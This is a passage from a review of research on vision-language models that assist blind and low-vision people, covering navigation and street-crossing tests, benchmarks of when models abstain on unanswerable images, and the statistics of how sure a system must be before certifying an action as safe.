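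The distances are also doubtful. The larger model had estimated them visually, and nobody compared them with measurements. In the examples Choudhary and colleagues print, most objects are described as "approximately 1 meter" away, whether they are doors, desks or stoves. One stage of the training also deducted points for phrases such as "appears to be" and "I cannot". The resulting descriptions sound precise, but a blind listener cannot tell whether a distance was measured or guessed.

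On a Samsung Galaxy A55, the model took about 27 seconds to process each image. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second would cover more than 30 metres in that time, so the model would describe a place they had already left. A desktop Mac or a cloud processor took less than 2.5 seconds per image. Choudhary and colleagues say the system is not yet reliable enough for blind people to navigate safely on their own.

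In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt their guidance to the person receiving it. They turned videos of real places into editable 3D scenes and added obstacles such as cones, low barriers and overhanging branches. A reply to a blind user passed only if it communicated the risk, responded correctly to a blocked route, gave correct distances in steps and directions by clock face, and avoided purely visual language. On 1,931 test routes, the best of seven small open models passed 43.6% of the time and the worst 11.8%.

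A failed reply would not necessarily have led to a collision, because an otherwise correct warning also fails if it gives the wrong clock direction. But the prompts gave the models help that a phone camera would not, including the distance to the goal, the direction of the obstacle, and hints about which side to pass it on. Scores also fell when Hu and colleagues tried 30 routes in real places, although so few routes give only a rough idea of the drop.

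Hu and colleagues' most worrying conclusion is that models overlook constraints specific to blind people far more often than they invent them. The models judged the same route twice, once for a humanoid robot and once for a blind pedestrian. A low barrier that the robot can walk round may be a serious risk to someone who cannot see it. Idefics3 was right about the robot but wrong about the blind person on 38.4% of routes, while the best model made this mistake on 2.2%. No model was right about the blind person but wrong about the robot on more than 1% of routes. An assistant with this tendency would give more false all-clears than needless warnings.

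### "Is it safe to cross?"

In *Is it safe to cross?*, Hwang, Kwon and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V whether it was safe to cross the street. They steered a four-legged robot to pedestrian crossings and photographed the view ahead, to both sides and below, while one of them drove a car to create unsafe situations. GPT-4V rated 55 of the resulting images on a scale from −2 (totally unsafe) to 2 (totally safe).

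The model's rating matched the researchers' own in 25% of cases. Adding step-by-step instructions lowered this to 16%, partly because the model then treated even distant cars as a danger. Agreement was highest, at 45%, when the researchers added either outlines of detected objects or arrows showing the average direction of movement.

Hwang and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4V rated an unsafe crossing as safe. This rate of false all-clears is the figure a pedestrian most needs. Accuracy counts all wrong ratings equally, but rating a red light "totally unsafe" instead of "partially unsafe" does no harm, while rating an approaching car "totally safe" could kill someone. Most of the study's images showed unsafe situations, so a model could also raise its accuracy by calling more scenes unsafe. Hwang and colleagues think this explains the improvement from the object outlines.

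The arrows helped for a better reason, because they added information about movement that a still image lacks. In two of the published examples, GPT-4V first reported that no car was directly approaching the crossing, then reported a vehicle moving towards it once the arrows were added. In both cases it had already advised against crossing because the pedestrian signal was red, but the missed car would have mattered a great deal if the signal had been green.

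The rules for the correct answers are also flawed, because they treat "no moving car" and "not visible" alike. A scene could therefore get the top rating even if the camera footage did not show whether a car was coming, as long as the traffic light alongside was green and other people were crossing. A model trained on those labels would learn to certify crossings that it had not fully seen.

The later navigation tests do not provide the missing figure. Li and colleagues tested with chairs and indoor obstacles. Hu and colleagues can change the traffic lights in their scenes but score guidance round obstacles, not decisions to cross. Choudhary and colleagues leave crowded crossings and busy junctions for future work.

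### What people gain from imperfect descriptions

ChatGPT's live video was also useful to the people who tried it. It correctly identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa. When glare hid the label on another bar, it asked the participant to tilt the bar away from the light, then read the label aloud. This is a good model for handling a poor image, because the system identified the problem, suggested a fix that did not require sight, and answered once the label was readable.

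Descriptions also helped people move around. One woman with some sight in her left eye could not make out the glass doors at the entrance to a building. She asked for a different landmark, and ChatGPT told her to head for a bright area. She walked towards the light, listened for people coming in, and found the entrance. The description was vague, but she could check it against her own sight and hearing as she went.

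Others divided the work between the assistant and their usual aids. In hallways, participants with white canes seldom asked about obstacles the cane would find, and asked about signs and lifts instead. If ChatGPT was wrong about a sign, they walked to the wrong place, but they could still check their next step with the cane. One participant said he used the system alongside his hearing and that it would never replace mobility skills.

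This division of labour has limits. While searching for the umbrella, one woman asked whether there was any barrier between her and the wall, because people leave things lying around and she was afraid of slipping. She was, in effect, asking for certification that the way was clear. Canes also miss some hazards. Zandi and colleagues note that they sweep the ground and can miss a low sign or a branch at head height. A camera could add protection there, even if it caught only some of the hazards.

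It is fair to compare an assistant with how blind people travel now, not with perfect safety. Harvard's Mobilio app cut indoor collisions by 41% compared with a cane and Google Maps. This is more direct evidence of benefit than a high score for descriptions. But it does not show that the app could certify a road crossing as safe, because missing a single vehicle can do more harm than many indoor bumps.

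Evidence of this kind is scarce. Zandi and colleagues cite an earlier review of 75 navigation systems, which found that none had reached the most mature stages of development and that only 39% of projects had involved blind or low-vision people in the initial design.

### Whether newer models do better

Most of these studies tested models that their makers have since replaced, and few of them involved blind people directly.

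| Study | Systems tested | Test | Blind or low-vision participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | GPT-4V | 55 images of crossings | None |
| *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* | ChatGPT's live video, released in December 2024 | Nine tasks, indoors and outdoors | Eight |
| Kim and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL, InternLM-XComposer2-VL, OpenFlamingo and GPT-4o mini | Ratings of street descriptions | Six in the first round |
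| Li and colleagues | GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two LLaVA models | Photos of chairs and obstacles | None |
| Choudhary and colleagues | A small phone model built on SmolVLM2 | Descriptions of 458 video samples | None; 20 sighted people rated demonstration videos |
| Hu and colleagues | Seven open models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.6 | Routes through reconstructed scenes | None |

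Basic visual skills can improve a lot from one model to the next. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-4V at choosing the nearer chair (100% vs. 78%), counting (94% vs. 58%), and spotting vacant seats (80% vs. 40%).

But strong basic skills do not guarantee good guidance. On a sample of 200 routes, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave acceptable guidance for a blind user only 42.5% of the time, the same as a much smaller open model. Gemini 3.6, the newest model in any of these tests, reached 51.5%. But it did worse than GPT-4o at guiding wheelchair users (20.5% against 38.2%), so a newer model may be better for one group of users and not for another.

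Better vision would probably reduce some of the errors in the ChatGPT trial, such as the nonexistent staircase. But better vision alone would not fix the lack of unprompted warnings, because even a model that recognises every obstacle can't warn the user in time if the product lets it speak only when asked a question.

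## Can models tell when an image does not settle the question?

The first public dataset for studying this problem consists of photos that blind people took. VizWiz began in May 2011 as a phone app that let people take a picture, record a spoken question about it and receive an answer. Gurari, Li and colleagues turned 31,173 of these questions into a dataset for training and testing models (*VizWiz Grand Challenge*, 2018). They showed each photo and question to ten paid crowd workers, who could reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor to use, or "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. The workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable. Wu and colleagues incorrectly cite this figure as 38%.

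Earlier datasets took their pictures from the web or generated them artificially, and were mostly built on the assumption that the picture contained the answer. Blind photographers can't check that it does, and may not know that a finger is covering the lens. In several of the unanswerable examples that Gurari and colleagues print, someone asks, just before a physical act, what type of pills they have, when something expires, or what temperature the oven is set to. The dataset probably contains fewer questions about medicines than people ask, because the researchers removed photos showing prescriptions, faces, or addresses to protect privacy.

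### What people ask that a camera cannot answer

Newer tests also start from what users want to know. For *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment. Of these, 87% used AI for visual assistance or would consider it. Inaccuracy was a major complaint, and respondents often said they struggled to check answers. Some reported that AI mistook shadows for obstacles or failed to recognise hazards.

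The researchers then tested 12 openly available models on five tasks, including VizWiz questions and videos that blind and low-vision people had recorded. In one video, the person asks what a parcel says. The footage doesn't show enough to tell, but a model answers "Amazon". Another example shows the opposite error. A model correctly reads a book's title from a photo when asked in English, but replies that the question cannot be answered when asked in Greek. The photo is the same, so the abstention reflects the language of the question rather than a lack of evidence.

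Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, says that models tend to sound surest on the hardest questions, even if they lack the evidence to answer (quoted in Hildebrandt, 2026, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*). Hildebrandt gives the number of models as 13 instead of 12.

Household robots receive unanswerable questions too, often because of how people phrase them. Wu and colleagues showed 50 people videos from a camera moving through homes and collected 500 questions these people might ask a robot. Two annotators tried to answer each question from the video, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators concluded that a robot should abstain on 32.4% of the questions.

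Wu and colleagues sorted the reasons for abstaining into five kinds and built a test called AbstainEQA, with 1,636 unanswerable questions and as many answerable ones. Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

| Reason to abstain | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is missing | "Who repaired the stair railing?" | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
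| The robot would have to touch something | "What is inside the box?" | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The question assumes something false | "What material is the teddy bear?", when there is none | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| Several objects fit the description | "What is on the white cabinet?", when there are two | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
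| All questions | | 22.2% | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall recall of the six models in the main comparison, but its recall was less than half that of humans. This average combines failures with very different consequences. Telling someone that a painting is beautiful does no harm, and choosing one of two white cabinets usually does little, but choosing one of two pill bottles in the same way could be dangerous.

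In the wet-floor example that opens the paper, a robot that has never been in the bathroom tells an elderly user that the floor is dry. On questions like this, where the evidence is missing, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained 86% of the time, which makes it look much safer than its overall score suggests. Other models did far worse on the same questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 2.6%.

### Abstaining unprompted and when asked

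Telling a model that it may abstain can make it abstain more often without making it better at judging when to do so. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, an instruction warning that a question might require abstention. The share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained (recall) rose from 29% to 76%, but the share of its abstentions that were justified (precision) fell from 77% to 57%. Abstaining at random would have given a precision of about 50%, because half of the test questions were unanswerable. The share of questions on which the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining stayed at about 60%.

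Extended reasoning before the answer did not help either. Wu and colleagues compared versions of the same models with and without it. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B abstained on 22% of the unanswerable questions, while the ordinary version abstained on 31%.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) reports a much larger gap between what models do unprompted and what they can do when asked. Its test, VAD-R, uses unedited photographs. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers kept those whose wording gave little clue to whether the photo contained the answer. A second model then checked that the photos lacked the evidence needed to answer the unanswerable questions. In about half of these questions, the relevant detail was too small or lacked resolution. In 44% it was hidden from view, and some questions had both problems. A human expert confirmed 93 of 100 sampled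 annotations.

He and Chen first gave 11 models only a photo and a question. On average, the eight open models abstained on 11% of the unanswerable questions and the three commercial models on 16%. Then they asked the models whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, and told them to reply only yes or no. The open models recognised 78% of the unanswerable questions and the commercial ones 95%.

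These are the results for the newest models in the test, along with Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Model | Abstained when given only the question | Recognised as unanswerable when asked | Answerable questions it judged answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
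| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |

Readers need the last column to interpret the one before it. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised almost every unanswerable question, but it also rejected more than 60% of the answerable ones, so much of its apparent success came from rejecting most questions. GPT-5.4-mini did about equally well on both kinds, which is evidence that it could tell them apart. Qwen3.6-27B's score is harder to trust because He and Chen used the same model to approve the unanswerable questions for the test.

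An app could ask the model this second question before showing the user an answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, this would catch many unsupported answers but would also withhold about one good answer in ten. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it would withhold most of the good answers. With either model, the check tests only whether the photo answers the question, not whether an action is safe.

### What the model's internal state reveals

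He and Chen also looked for signs of answerability inside two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. As a model processes a photo and question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the model produced its first word. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states for answerable questions, did the same for unanswerable ones, and drew a line from one average to the other. They could then score a new question by where it fell along that line:

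z = (h − c) · d / σ

Here *h* is the hidden state for the new question, *c* is the midpoint between the two averages, *d* is the direction of the line, and σ is the typical spread of the training questions along it. A positive score means the question falls on the answerable side.

The scores separated the two kinds of question well in the later layers. In the most important test, the line came from runs in which the model judged answerability and was applied to runs in which it simply answered. A randomly chosen answerable question then scored higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 90% of the time in the 3B model and 94% in the 7B model, compared with 50% for guessing. So even while these models were inventing answers, their hidden states contained much of the information needed to abstain.

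He and Chen suggest that training rewards giving an answer so strongly that this information has little effect on the words the model produces. That fits the results, but this kind of probe shows only that researchers can extract the information, not that the model uses it. The signal may also be specific to the kinds of question in VAD-R. He and Chen tried an existing detector that uses the 3B model's scores for its possible first words. It was right 81% of the time on VAD-R but 50% on TUBench, an older test that includes tables, geometry problems and computer code. An assistant that relied on such a detector could therefore miss unfamiliar types of gaps in the evidence.

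### Hidden objects and misleading views

Real photographs differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what makes a model abstain. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing one thing at a time in computer-generated rooms. In one set of tests, they placed furniture between the camera and a target object and measured how much of the target was still visible. When less than 5% was visible, questions about the target's size or position became unanswerable. They instructed the models to choose "Cannot determine" if the image did not provide enough evidence.

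About 22% of the questions in this set were unanswerable. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-4o would abstain on about 14 of the 22 unanswerable ones, but also on about 19 answerable ones. GPT-5-mini would abstain on only two unanswerable questions and one answerable one. Gemini 3.0 Flash came closest to a good balance and would abstain on 11 unanswerable questions and seven answerable ones.

No model had both precision and recall above 55%. The models differed greatly in how readily they abstained, but those that abstained most often also abstained when they had enough evidence. A more detailed prompt, which told GPT-5-mini to check visibility and viewpoint first, raised its abstention on unanswerable questions from 8% to 30%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66% to 55%.

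The other set of tests used misleading perspective, with both objects in view but the smaller one looking larger. Seven of the eight models gave the answer that matched the misleading appearance more than half the time. Abstention rates ranged from 1% to 38%. A low rate is less of a fault here than with hidden objects, because the true sizes can sometimes be worked out from the geometry of the room. It is more concerning that the models answered wrongly without any sign of doubt.

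Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect on real photographs without measuring the objects. They showed models the same two objects photographed from two positions, one closer to each object, and asked which object was physically larger. Moving the camera doesn't change an object's size, so a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 30 of 35 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 23. In each contradiction, the model chose whichever object looked larger in each photo.

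Zhang and colleagues could easily read off which object looked larger from inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but did little better than chance at reading off which object was actually larger. He and Chen found a strong signal for answerability in the same model. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues looked for the true size, not for a sign that the view was unreliable. But they suggest that asking a model to check its evidence will work better when something is missing than when the picture is complete but misleading. A model may also fail to detect that it needs a more informative view, even if it can pick one out.

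### How thick the fog has to be

Few tests measure how bad an image must get before a model starts to abstain. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, did this by adding simulated fog to 1,000 photographs containing vehicles or other outdoor objects. They described the fog by its visibility in metres, meaning the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. If the visibility is *V*, an object at distance *z* keeps this fraction of its contrast:

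t = e^(−3.912 z / V)

The number 3.912 is the natural logarithm of 50, so an object keeps 2% of its contrast when its distance equals the visibility. The scenes had a typical depth of about 14 metres. An object that far away keeps 42% of its contrast when visibility is 62.5 metres, 3% at 15.6 metres and 0.1% at 7.8 metres.

Fauzan and Surya drew a red box around one object in each photo and asked five small open models to identify it from four options. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy was 97% at 62.5 metres, 74% at 15.6 metres, 38% at 7.8 metres and 25% at 3.9 metres, the same as guessing. The probability that the model gave to its chosen option, which they used as a measure of confidence, fell only from 99% to 80% over the same range. When they asked the model to state its confidence as a number, it still gave 90 out of 100 on average.

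Fauzan and Surya compared models by finding the visibility at which accuracy had fallen halfway from its clear-weather level to chance, then looking for the same halfway point in confidence. In the four models that were confident on clear images, accuracy reached the halfway point at between 12.1 and 14.1 metres, but confidence had still not reached it at 1.95 metres, the thickest fog tested. The fog would therefore have to be at least 6.2 times as thick (12.1 / 1.95) for confidence to reach its halfway point as for accuracy to reach its own.

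Thicker fog would probably not have closed the gap. Fauzan and Surya also showed the models a plain grey image, and the average confidence of these four was still between 69% and 84%, above the halfway point for each. A system that abstains when confidence drops below that point would rarely have abstained, even when the image showed nothing. The confidence of the fifth model, SmolVLM2, did fall with its accuracy, but it was low even in clear weather.

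Offering an explicit way to abstain worked much better, but the wording mattered. At 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" on 85% of the questions, and abstained on 53% when the option was "I don't know". The wording made less difference to the other three confident models, and hardly any to Gemma-4-E2B (92% against 91%). SmolVLM2 chose the longer option for 96% of the clear images, so the option was useless for that model.

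The benefit almost disappeared for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a bus. The researchers again let the models say that the image was too unclear, but the four confident models abstained on at most 10% of these questions at 7.8 metres and on 1% or less at 1.95 metres. In the thickest fog they answered "no" to almost everything, even when the correct answer was "yes".

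This matters because people usually ask a yes-or-no question when they want permission to act. Fauzan and Surya didn't ask about traffic, but if a model answered "Is there a car coming?" in the same way, it would give a false all-clear in thick fog. Asking "What can you see on the road?" might be safer, because the models abstained much more often when asked to identify something.

Common robustness tests could miss the collapse. ImageNet-C, a standard set of image distortions, has five levels of fog. Fauzan and Surya calculated that these correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres, at which their models still did almost as well as on clear photos.

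The distances in metres are approximate because the researchers used another model to estimate depth. If those estimates were all wrong by the same proportion, every distance would change but the factor of 6.2 would stay the same. The models tested were all small, with two to five billion parameters. Nobody measured how well people identify the same objects in the same fog.

### When there is no image at all

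The simplest test is to remove the image, because any specific visual answer is then unfounded. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models often described images they had not been given. Fauzan and Surya describe a similar result from DriveBench, a 2025 test of 12 vision-language models on driving questions with clear images, degraded images and no images. The models often answered from general knowledge or hints in the question. In a car, a plausible description of an ordinary road could hide a camera failure.

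When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a sample of their questions without the pictures, it still abstained on 49% of those about objects hidden in the picture. With the pictures, it abstained on 56%, only seven percentage points more, so much of its original score may have had little to do with the image.

A model can also pass this test with one question format and fail it with another. Fauzan and Surya showed the four confident models a plain grey image. The models chose the "too unclear" option on 85% to 100% of questions that asked them to identify the object in the box, but on only 0% to 3% of yes-or-no questions.

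An app can detect a failed upload with ordinary software before the question reaches a model. A photo that looks normal but doesn't show the one detail the user needs is much harder to detect, and He and Chen's results suggest that models seldom point out unprompted that the detail is missing.

### Tests that give away the answer

Some tests overstate how well a model judges the evidence, because the question or the picture reveals which answer the test expects. He and Chen checked for this by training a simple classifier to predict whether a question was answerable from only its text or only its picture. On MM-UPD, a set of unsolvable multiple-choice problems, the classifier was right 90% of the time from the text alone. TUBench's creators made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and the classifier detected the blanks from the picture alone in more than 99% of cases.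 On VAD-R, it did no better than chance from either the text or the picture, although it had only 300 questions to learn from.

AbstainEQA has the same weakness. A simple word-counting program that Wu and colleagues trained on its questions decided correctly whether to abstain 86% of the time, without any video. Words such as "who" were strong clues, because a robot can seldom tell who did something before it arrived. A model trained on both the questions and the videos did no better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's good score on questions with missing evidence could therefore come partly from recognising typical unanswerable questions rather than from noticing what the robot had failed to see.

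Such clues are absent when an assistant most needs to abstain. "Can I cross now?" has the same wording whether the view is clear or a van is blocking it. "Is the bathroom floor wet?" can be answered only if the robot has just inspected the bathroom. A fair test would ask the same question about a scene that settles it and one that does not, then count how often the model answers the first and abstains on the second. Zhang and colleagues come closest to this test by keeping the room the same and changing what the camera can see.

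### Why the scores differ so much

The share of unanswerable questions that models decline to answer ranges from almost none to almost all. Much of the difference comes from how researchers gave models the option to decline.

| Test | How the model could abstain | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, questions to robots | No prompt to consider abstaining | 1% to 43% |
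| He and Chen, question only | No prompt to consider abstaining | 0% to 23% |
| He and Chen, asked about answerability | Yes or no | 50% to 99% |
| Zhang and colleagues, hidden objects | "Cannot determine" as an option | 8% to 64% |
| Fauzan and Surya, identifying an object in a grey image | "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" as an option | 85% to 100% (four confident models) |
| Fauzan and Surya, yes-or-no question about a grey image | The same option | 0% to 3% (four confident models) |

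These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the questions differ as well as the instructions. But He and Chen's two rows use the same photos, questions and models, so the difference between them must come from what the researchers asked the models to do. A blind person usually gives an assistant only a photo and a question, so the model isn't prompted to consider whether it can answer unless the developer has added that instruction. Models may therefore do much better on a test that lists "Cannot determine" as an option than they do in actual use.

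In these tests, models often answer without adequate evidence, and encouraging them to abstain can make them withhold good answers. The results conflict on whether models lack the ability to recognise insufficient evidence. He and Chen's results suggest that GPT-5.4-mini can usually do so when asked, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 chose "Cannot determine" for only 21% of the questions about hidden objects. One likely reason for the difference is that a list of options still encourages the model to pick an answer, while He and Chen's second prompt asked only whether the evidence was sufficient.

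None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, and the newest models they include are mostly small or low-cost versions. Among those, the newer models were not more willing to abstain. Qwen3.8-27B abstained unprompted about as often as Qwen3.6-27B on VAD-R. GPT-5.4 abstained on far fewer of the questions about hidden objects than the much older GPT-4o, though it also answered more of the answerable questions correctly (59% against 44%). Stronger models will probably read small labels and recognise distant vehicles that these models missed, which will make some questions answerable. Other photos will still not settle the question, such as those in which a van hides the road.

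## How sure must a system be before it says "safe"?

A photo of a street can never completely rule out an unseen vehicle. An assistant that waited for certainty would never certify a crossing, so the developer has to decide how small the chance of an unseen vehicle must be before the assistant says "safe." That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the chance that the action is unsafe, given the image. Let *H* be the harm from a false all-clear, and *D* the harm from declining to certify a safe action, usually a delay. Assume for now that the other two outcomes do no harm, where the person acts safely or stays put when acting would have been dangerous.

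If the assistant certifies, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, so the average cost is *pH*. If it declines, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and the average cost is (1 − *p*)*D*. Certifying is the better choice only if

pH < (1 − p)D

Adding *pD* to both sides gives *p*(*D* + *H*) < *D*, and so

p < D / (D + H)

If a false all-clear is 10,000 times as bad as a needless wait, the assistant should certify a crossing only when *p* is below 1 in 10,001. Certifying every crossing that was more likely safe than not would treat a collision as no worse than a wait at the kerb. At *p* = 1%, a crossing is very probably safe, but the assistant must still decline to certify it, so a refusal does not imply that the action is dangerous.

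The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) dealt with characters corrupted by poor printing or equipment noise. The machine could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow's design minimised either the average loss from the machine's decisions or, where nobody could say how bad each mistake was, the error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the general relation between errors and rejections.

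*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises Chow's cost-based rule as abstaining whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. Chow assigned the same loss to every rejection, whereas *D* applies only if the action was safe. Using a fixed loss would give a threshold of *D*/*H*, or 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,001, so the difference hardly matters when the stakes are high.

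A system can follow the rule without knowing *p* exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection that is a fifth as bad as an error. The system should then answer whenever it is more than 80% sure, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. At a kerb, the decision is also the same whether *p* is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a million, but the developer needs good evidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000.

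### How often a good detector is wrong

Suppose an assistant looks at 10,000 crossing scenes, of which 500 are unsafe. It catches 99% of the unsafe scenes and clears 95% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe scenes | Safe scenes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 5 | 9,025 | 9,030 |
| Not cleared | 495 | 475 | 970 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Five of the 9,030 all-clears are false, or about 1 in 1,800. That is more than five times the limit of 1 in 10,000. A person who got four all-clears a day would get a false one about every 15 months, and 10,000 such users would together get about 22 false all-clears a day. To meet the limit, the system would have to catch 99.8% of the unsafe scenes.

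The result also depends on how often the scenes are unsafe. People have more reason to ask for help where they cannot judge the traffic themselves, and those places are probably more dangerous than average. If half of the 10,000 scenes were unsafe, the same detector would clear 50 unsafe scenes and 4,750 safe ones. One all-clear in 96 would then be false, and the same person would get a false one every 24 days.

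*H* is an average over the possible outcomes of a false all-clear, including those in which the driver brakes and no one is hurt. That average varies from street to street. *Crossing Where There Is No Traffic Control* (Sauerburger, 2012) cites an experiment on two-lane residential streets, with drivers close enough to hit the pedestrian if they didn't stop. Of these drivers, 41% stopped for a pedestrian without a white cane and 87% for one using a cane. But *Blind and Sighted Pedestrians' Judgments of Gaps in Traffic at Roundabouts* (Guth, Ashmead and colleagues, 2005) found that the site affected drivers' behaviour more than a cane or guide dog did. A false all-clear will usually do more harm on a fast road than on a slow one, even if the assistant's error rate is the same.

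### How much testing the claim needs

If the true rate of false all-clears is *r*, the chance of getting *n* independent all-clears without an error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 all-clears with no errors. The assistant in the example would need about 33,000 scenes to produce that many. If one all-clear turned out to be false, the developer would need about 47,000 all-clears in total.

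Existing tests are far too small for this. Hwang and colleagues used 55 images of crossings. Even if GPT-4V had correctly cleared all 55, its true rate of false all-clears could still have been 5%. Users cannot measure the rate from their own experience either, because at four all-clears a day, 30,000 would take more than 20 years.

Developers can also fool themselves by trying many confidence thresholds on the same test data and keeping the one that happens to look best. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), which describes a method for controlling errors in VLMs, uses an exact version of the bound above and corrects for this by dividing the permitted chance of being wrong among all the thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds and a 5% overall chance of being wrong, a developer would need about 60,000 error-free all-clears instead of 30,000.

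The trials must also be independent and match the conditions of use. A thousand video frames from one junction on one afternoon provide little more evidence than a single scene. A perfect record in daylight does not show how the system will perform in rain at night. Each new version of the model also needs a new test.

A developer can test with fewer scenes by using only unsafe ones, because only those can lead to false all-clears. If 5% of the scenes people meet are unsafe, the assistant in the example can miss at most 0.18% of them, and a developer could show this with about 1,700 unsafe scenes and no misses. If half are unsafe, it would take more than 31,000. The developer also needs to know how common unsafe scenes are, and to test with dangers as hard to spot as the ones people meet.

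### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk describe the tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Coverage is the share of all questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the assistant in the example always either certifies or abstains, its coverage is 90.3% and its selective risk is 0.055%.

As *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) explains, the usual way to control coverage and risk is to give each answer a confidence score and release only those above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are reliable, lowers risk as well. Plotting risk at every level of coverage gives a risk–coverage curve.

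*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) traces such a curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. When the model answered 98.7% of the questions, 23.6% of its answers were wrong. With a higher threshold, it answered 63.7% and got 9.4% of those wrong, which is still over 900 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The questions were about everyday events rather than safety, and the model is old. Even so, a newer system would need to improve enormously to meet that limit, and a stricter threshold alone would not be enough.

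Any system can reach a low risk by answering almost nothing, so risk and coverage need to be read together. If one assistant is wrong in 1% of its answers at 40% coverage and another in 2% at 80%, these figures don't show which is better at recognising its own mistakes. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing language models at the same coverage. A model trained to abstain gives only one pair of risk and coverage figures, so the researchers adjust the other system's threshold until it answers the same share of questions, then compare the error rates.

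Researchers often summarise a curve by the area beneath it, where smaller is better. This is less useful for certification, because most of the area comes from levels of coverage at which the error rate would be unacceptable. The developer needs to know the highest coverage at which the risk stays below the limit, which may be zero. The procedure in *Look Again Before You Abstain* picks the loosest threshold that meets the target, and abstains from everything if none does.

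Each kind of certificate also needs its own curve, because combining different kinds of request can hide the danger. Suppose 1% of an assistant's answers certify that a crossing is safe, and one in ten of those is false. These errors add only 0.1 percentage points to the assistant's overall error rate, and a slight improvement in reading labels would cancel that out.

### Why confidence cannot stand in for *p*

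A model's confidence usually applies to a different statement than *p* does, so 99.99% confidence does not imply that *p* is 1 in 10,000. A model can be almost certain, and right, that no car is visible, even though a parked van hides half of the road and the chance that a car is approaching is several per cent.

The model's confidence scores are also too coarse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The model in Ortiz's test was very well calibrated, with an average gap of 1.8 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. That gap is still 180 times as large as a risk of 1 in 10,000, so a model can be well calibrated on average and still not distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

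Confidence also may not fall when the evidence gets worse. Ortiz cut the number of video frames from as many as 18 to six, and the model's median confidence stayed at 90%. Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the available evidence. The data also allow a milder reading, because at the same confidence threshold the system answered fewer questions (53.7% instead of 63.7%), which kept its error rate at about 9%. A third of the questions were also of a kind that a single frame can answer, so removing frames did not always remove evidence. Fauzan and Surya's fog experiment supports Ortiz's conclusion more strongly, because four models stayed confident while only guessing.

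*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons to abstain. An input may be ambiguous, like a distant car at dusk that could be parked or moving, or it may be unlike anything in the training data, like a street seen through a cracked lens. A score based on the model's output can help with ambiguous inputs but may be badly wrong on the unfamiliar kind. For unfamiliar inputs, developers can add a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before the model answers.

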